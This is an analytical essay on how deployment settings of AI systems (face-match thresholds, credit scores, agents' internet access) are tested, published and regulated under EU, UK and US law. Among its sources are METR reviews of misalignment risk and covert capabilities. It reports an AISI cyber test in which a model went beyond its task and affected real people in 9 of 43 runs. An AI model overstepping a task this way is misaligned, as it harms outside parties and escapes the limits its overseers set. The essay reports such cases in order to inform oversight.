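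After that, the system can run on live cases for a few weeks without anyone acting on its output. A bank can score new applicants under the planned settings while its existing rules still decide who gets a loan. This shows how many people the new settings would refuse, and from which groups. It can't show whether people whom the old rules turned away would have repaid, so a bank that plans to lend more freely also needs a small trial with real loans. A silent run of police cameras still scans people's faces, so the force needs a legal basis for it. Testing an agent requires copies of the websites and databases it will use, and somebody must check that it can't reach the originals.

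Monitoring begins at launch. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, treat it as a statistical problem in which auditors set a limit on some error and keep estimating the risk that the system has exceeded it. Suppose a police force expects two wrong alerts a month and investigates any month with six or more. If the true rate hasn't changed, the chance of an investigation is only 1.7% in a given month but about 18% over twelve months. Raising the threshold to seven cuts the twelve-month chance to about 5%. But if the true rate doubles to four a month, the force will then take nine months on average to notice, rather than about five. The force has to choose this threshold, too, by weighing needless investigations against slower detection.

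Finally, the deployer should test again when something changes. In the spirit of Srivastava's proposal, it can repeat only the tests that the change affects:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the model | Nearly everything |
| New threshold | The error counts, and the rehearsal if staff will get more flags |
| List twice as long | The error counts for the new length, and the rehearsal |
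| New reviewers or longer shifts | The rehearsal |
| No change, but a year has passed | A sample of recent cases, because the crowd or the applicants may have changed |

A rule like this would have required police chiefs to count how many true matches were lost under the stricter face-search threshold before they restored the old one in 2024.

### Figures to publish

Outsiders can judge a system only if the deployer publishes enough about it. A minimum set would be:

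- the model's version, the threshold and the length of the list, with the dates on which each was in force
- the number of cases examined and flagged, and how many flags proved right, proved wrong or remain unresolved
- the share of known targets that the system missed in tests
- both kinds of error for each group, with the number of people tested
- the reviewers' error rate on planted cases and their average time per flag
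- the number of cases escalated, appealed and reversed
- the error rate in a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged
- the level of each error at which the deployer would change the settings or stop.

The Metropolitan Police's records of its live cameras already cover most of the first two items, so publishing them is clearly feasible. Deployers will probably like the last item least, but without it they can call almost any result acceptable. Deployers should also choose their measures before they see the results. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica called it discriminatory because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score was equally reliable for each group. They reached opposite conclusions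 because they had picked different definitions of fairness.

Some deployers have good reason to keep the threshold secret. If a bank announced that it checks every transfer above a certain fraud score, thieves would try to stay just below it. The bank could publish its error rates and give the threshold to an auditor. The reason for secrecy is weak for police face searches, because a burglar can't easily keep his face's match score below the threshold.

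### What limits these tests

Cost is the most obvious limit. A police force that wants to show a wrong-match rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of six groups needs about 18,000 searches without an error. A national police body can afford this, but a landlord who screens a few dozen tenants a year can't. Organisations with the same software could share the error counts and each run only their own rehearsal. Agents are harder to test because they have so many settings. Ten on-off settings make 1,024 combinations. Six well-chosen combinations are enough to try every pair of settings together, but a tester looking for rare failures must run each of the six thousands of times.

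A developer also can't test settings that its customers haven't chosen yet. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar problem with a motor for electric cars. A carmaker might fit one to each wheel or a single one to the rear axle, and a supplier who doesn't know which has to analyse every arrangement. They found this harder than analysing an actual design. A chatbot developer has far more kinds of customer than a motor supplier. The developer can reasonably test the most common uses and the most dangerous ones, publish the range it covered and warn deployers that its results don't apply outside that range.

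Much of the best evidence is private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to internal data but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected them. It is useful for readers to learn what a well-informed outsider thinks, but they can't check the reasoning.

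The last difficulty is that few harms have been recorded. A test can show that one threshold produces ten times as many wrong matches as another. But to predict wrongful arrests, a police force would also need to know how often a wrong match leads to one, and the 15 known cases in the United States are far too few to estimate that for a single force. The test can still rank the thresholds, as long as officers treat a match the same way under each. If a stricter threshold makes officers trust the remaining matches more, some of the benefit will disappear.

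### Why tests of dangerous abilities still matter

Some model-centric tests are valuable because their results apply under almost any settings. If a model can't carry out a cyberattack even with good tools and no safeguards, a careless deployer can't cause one by choosing the wrong filter.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its first supporting claim was that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently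 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions were not changed. The review is more credible because the evaluators were this critical under those terms. Their reasoning also seriously qualifies the case for concentrating on settings, because they thought that, for the worst harms, the limits of the models' abilities were protecting people more than anything the deployer had set up.

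A test of abilities has to give the model every advantage, including the best instructions, useful tools and no filters, because a weak result under poor conditions proves little. Testing a system as it will be run is nearly the opposite, and testers should not confuse the two kinds of result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate is not a good estimate for a public product with its filters on, but the result shows what the filters may have to stop. It also led the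 institute to stop allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Evidence that a model lacks an ability can go out of date quickly. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A second review that month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A deployer that moves to a new version may lose the protection that the old model's limits gave it, even if it keeps the same safeguards and settings. It therefore needs to test each new version's abilities.

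## Assigning responsibility for the settings

A developer can usually test a model more thoroughly than its customers can, but only the customers know what they will use it for. For example, the supplier of a face-matching algorithm can measure its errors at every threshold on a set of test pictures, while a chain of shops that uses it knows its own cameras, its list of banned shoplifters and what its guards do after an alert. Choosing a sensible threshold takes both kinds of knowledge, and each company can easily assume that the other has chosen it.

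Suppose the supplier tests its software with a list of 10,000 faces and recommends a threshold at which one innocent customer in 6,000 sets off an alert. The shops load 100,000 faces and keep the recommended threshold. Wrong matches grow roughly in proportion to the size of the list, so about one innocent customer in 600 now sets off an alert. Nobody chose that error rate, because the supplier picked the threshold for a shorter list and the shops never changed it.

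### Defaults, manuals and contracts

Customers who never change the default threshold use the one the supplier chose. NEC's default of 0.6 suited police cameras fairly well, but Amazon's default of 80% did not suit police searches at all. A supplier could ship the software with no default, so that it wouldn't start until someone entered a threshold and a name. That would at least record who chose the threshold, but a small shop might enter the first number it found online.

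A strict default is probably better. A deployer that loses leads or stock because the threshold is too strict has a reason to complain, while strangers harmed by a threshold that is too loose may never learn why a guard followed them. In 2024, police forces objected to the stricter face-search threshold within weeks, but the people whom the old threshold had wrongly flagged to investigators were in no position to object.

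A manual can attach conditions to a setting, such as using it only with lists no longer than the supplier has tested. But Amazon's advice that police should use a 99% confidence threshold did not change what its software did at 80%. Such advice matters more where the law requires customers to follow it.

Contracts mostly settle which company pays when something goes wrong. They can also require training, but the agreement on Florida's face database apparently required it only for people who ran searches, not for the officer who acted on a result. A shopper wrongly stopped by guards is not a party to the contract, so it protects her only if one of the companies enforces it. The supplier also needs a way to detect breaches. A supplier that runs a chatbot on its own servers can often see what a customer is doing and close the account, but one whose software runs on police computers usually can't.

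### What the EU's AI Act will ask of each side

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides these duties by statute. For "high-risk" systems, which include remote face recognition, credit scoring and many police and hiring tools, the main division is:

| | Provider (developer) | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write them, including the system's accuracy and what may reduce it | Follow them |
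| Human oversight | Build the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Data | Use suitable data to train and test the model | Use relevant and representative inputs, as far as it controls them |
| Records | Make the system log events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
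| Before use | Show that the system meets the Act's requirements | In some cases, assess the effect on people's rights |

The Act sets no threshold, but it makes the supplier's instructions much more important. If they limit the list to 10,000 faces, the shops break Article 26 by loading 100,000. If they don't mention list length, the supplier has probably failed in its duty to explain what affects accuracy. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how far people followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm.

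Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that score individuals, and life and health insurers. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it might harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This covers many of the settings that model-centric tests leave out, but an ordinary shop that uses face recognition doesn't have to do the assessment.

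A deployer can also become a provider. If a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, it takes on the provider's duties, and the original developer must normally give it information to help. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that one obligation on the original developer lapses if it expressly said that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A developer could put that prohibition in every contract, which would leave the deployer with more duties than the developer despite knowing less about the model.

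The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* argues that overseers lack real authority if a manager reviews their overrides as exceptions. That seems too strong, since call screeners in Allegheny County caught many miscalculated scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. But it is a fair warning about organisations where overriding the software takes more effort than agreeing with it.

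### The two-person check

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. Article 14(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The duty formally falls on the provider, who must design the system and its instructions so that deployers work this way. Deployers are bound by it because they must follow the instructions.

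The rule would have forced Rite Aid to have a second employee check before anyone followed a customer around the shop. It is weaker for police. EU or national lawmakers can drop the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator, so the two could be a police operator and the investigating officer.

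A rule that sets how many people must check a facial recognition match, but doesn't require any of them to find other evidence, might achieve little, as Robert Williams's arrest shows. A state examiner, a Detroit detective and a security contractor all dealt with his photograph before police arrested him.

Police who search recorded pictures for a particular suspect will need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. But they won't need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence, and such identification is the main purpose of searches like those on the UK's national database.

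These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for applying Articles 14, 26 and 27 to the systems discussed here. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

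The same amendments banned AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or sexual images of children, the kind of images Grok was producing in January. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. In this case, the EU prohibited the systems outright instead of dividing up responsibility for their settings.

### When producing a score is the decision

Until December 2027, people in the EU who want to challenge a credit decision have to rely mainly on older law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply, for instance where the person explicitly consents, but they come with safeguards such as the right to have a human reconsider the decision.

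Credit agencies used to argue that they were not responsible for loan decisions, because they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. An applicant who had been refused a loan had asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was low.

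The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the lender would have to give applicants an explanation without knowing how the score was calculated, while the agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain it to them.

This makes the agency's legal position depend on a setting that its customers control. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses 98% of applicants below its threshold, while the other has staff check the payslips of such applicants and lends to 40% of them. The agency has probably made a decision, in the legal sense, about the first bank's applicants, but it may not have made one about the second bank's, even though the model and the scores are identical.

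SCHUFA said after the ruling that most of its customers considered its score important but not usually decisive on its own. Banks have a reason to say so, since a decisive score brings legal trouble for everyone involved. A regulator could check this by counting how many people with low scores each bank lends to.

### The UK's plan for police face recognition

The AI Act does not apply in the UK, where police rely on their general powers and a mixture of other laws and guidance. The government used to defend this arrangement, referring six times to a "comprehensive legal framework" in one reply to a parliamentary committee, by Computer Weekly's count. But the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, called the arrangement a patchwork in need of clear and consistent laws.

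The new rules will come in a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales. As far as the government has explained, it would divide the settings like this:

| Setting | Where the rule would be |
|---|---|
| When police may use live cameras | Statute: use must be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area |
| Who supervises the police | Statute: a new independent body, which could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology |
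| Testing for bias by age, sex and race | Required, by independent testers, but the government has not said whether by statute or code |
| Detailed standards for police | A statutory code of practice |
| Use by shops and other businesses | A separate code |
| Thresholds, list lengths, retention periods and the number of reviewers | Not mentioned in the announcement, so presumably the code or the forces |

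It makes sense to keep the threshold out of the statute, because each algorithm has its own scale and Parliament can't pass an Act whenever the police update their software. But a statute could specify who chooses the threshold, and require that person to test any change before adopting it and to publish the results.

The test for using live cameras looks loose, because with 17,000 names on a list, wanted people *could* be at Oxford Circus on any afternoon. Much depends on whether officers need intelligence about a particular person or only about a busy street, and on who may be on the list. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said the law would set "parameters and principles" and that she would not expect police to use the cameras over an unpaid parking fine. Registered sex offenders are a harder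 case than people with unpaid fines. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their conditions. Police made nearly three times as many such stops as in 2025 and found a slightly lower share in breach.

The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, supports the plan but complains that the government has not said which safeguards will be in the statute and which in the code. The division matters because a code is easier to update or weaken than a statute. Webster also asks who will judge whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. The data protection regulator had asked for more specific rules in the legislation, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation on police use of facial*.

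Campaigners mainly want to take decisions away from the police. At present, a superintendent can authorise a live operation by the same force. Liberty, a civil liberties group, wants someone independent to approve every live deployment, and wants the law to limit deployments to a short list of purposes. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, would require independent approval only for the riskiest uses, as would the academics Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*. The narrower version seems more practical, because an outside official who had to approve hundreds of similar operations a year might well give each one little scrutiny, like a reviewer with 36 seconds per flag.

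The campaigners disagree about whether to copy the EU. Liberty takes the AI Act as its model, but Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards vague at best and easy to get around. Statewatch has a good argument, because the Act allows exceptions to both the two-person check and prior approval.

Police practice is changing before the bill arrives. In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld face recognition devices. Big Brother Watch objected that the devices scan people without their consent. A senior officer approves the place and time for a fixed camera in advance, but an officer with a handheld device chooses whose face to scan on the street. A rule about where wanted people might be would therefore control handheld scanning much less.

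The Home Office also said a new algorithm for searching stored pictures would be available to forces from 2027, so police are probably still using the old one. Scotland has no plans for such a law, and Webster said Police Scotland would be left to decide for itself what counts as necessary and proportionate (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*).

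### American laws for developers and for deployers

The newest US state laws concentrate on the companies that build the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

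These laws do cover some settings, because a developer is also a deployer when it uses its own models. SB 53 requires the framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, but it counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A wrongful arrest falls far below that threshold. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted as a reportable incident, since nobody died or was hurt. OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia after documenting the breach, far longer than either state's deadline, but both deadlines are for notifying state officials, not the victim.

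No general federal law governs how American deployers run AI systems. Their duties depend on the business they are in. A lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, regardless of who built the scoring system. Since 2023, employers in New York City have had to get an independent bias audit before using software to screen candidates. They must also publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race, but the law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software.

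Washington State comes closest to regulating the settings. Under a 2020 law, public agencies must test face recognition in operational conditions before using it for decisions with serious effects on people, follow the developer's guidance on getting good results, and have a trained person review those decisions. These steps would have caught much of what went wrong in Jacksonville Beach. The law doesn't apply to shops, where the main federal constraint is the general ban on unfair practices that the Federal Trade Commission used against Rite Aid.

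A large AI developer in the United States must plan for a disaster that may never happen, while a supermarket can often choose a face-match threshold without telling anyone. There is a decent argument for requiring this of developers, because a single failure by a frontier developer could be far worse than anything a supermarket can do, and a few very large companies are easier to supervise than thousands of shops, but that doesn't mean the shops need no rules.

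### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer may also try to restrict a customer's settings by contract. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which was already using its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The first restriction would keep human review between the model's choice of target and the shot, and the second would limit which people the system may examine.

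The Pentagon refused any restriction beyond the law, arguing that elected officials and the courts decide what the armed forces may do and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that the law did not yet account for what AI can work out about people from data the government can buy.

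Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer may know better than its customer how often a model misidentifies targets, although it could share its test results instead of insisting on a ban. The objection to surveillance would apply even if the model never made a mistake. A developer is entitled to refuse to take part, but it has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a country should allow, and Congress is better placed to decide that.

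In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

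The rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that insists on such restrictions. They don't decide whether the restrictions would have bound the Pentagon if it had agreed to them, but the appeals court's reasoning puts developers in an awkward position. A restriction on use does little unless the developer can detect a breach and act on it, and the government called the power to act a security risk. A customer with less power than the Pentagon would probably have had to accept Anthropic's terms or go elsewhere, which is easy if a rival sells a similar model without conditions.

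### Who controls a setting and who answers for it

For several of the settings in this and earlier sections, the people who can change them see few of the effects:

| Setting | Who can change it | Who sees the effects | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for searching the Police National Database | One chief constable, for all forces | Operators, investigators and wrongly suspected people whom police contact | The police, to the data regulator and the courts |
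| Watchlist for live cameras | The police force | Officers and the people they stop | The force |
| Score at which a bank refuses a loan | The bank | Refused applicants, who rarely know the threshold | The bank, and in the EU also the credit agency if the bank relies heavily on its score |
| When to report a chatbot user to the police | The AI company | Hardly anyone outside the company, until a police visit or an attack | Unsettled: courts are hearing claims against OpenAI |
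| An AI agent's internet access during tests | The developer | The owners of the sites it reaches | Unsettled in the Medicare case |
| Whether a person approves a weapon's targets | The military, and the developer only if a contract allows it | Soldiers and the people they fire on | The government |
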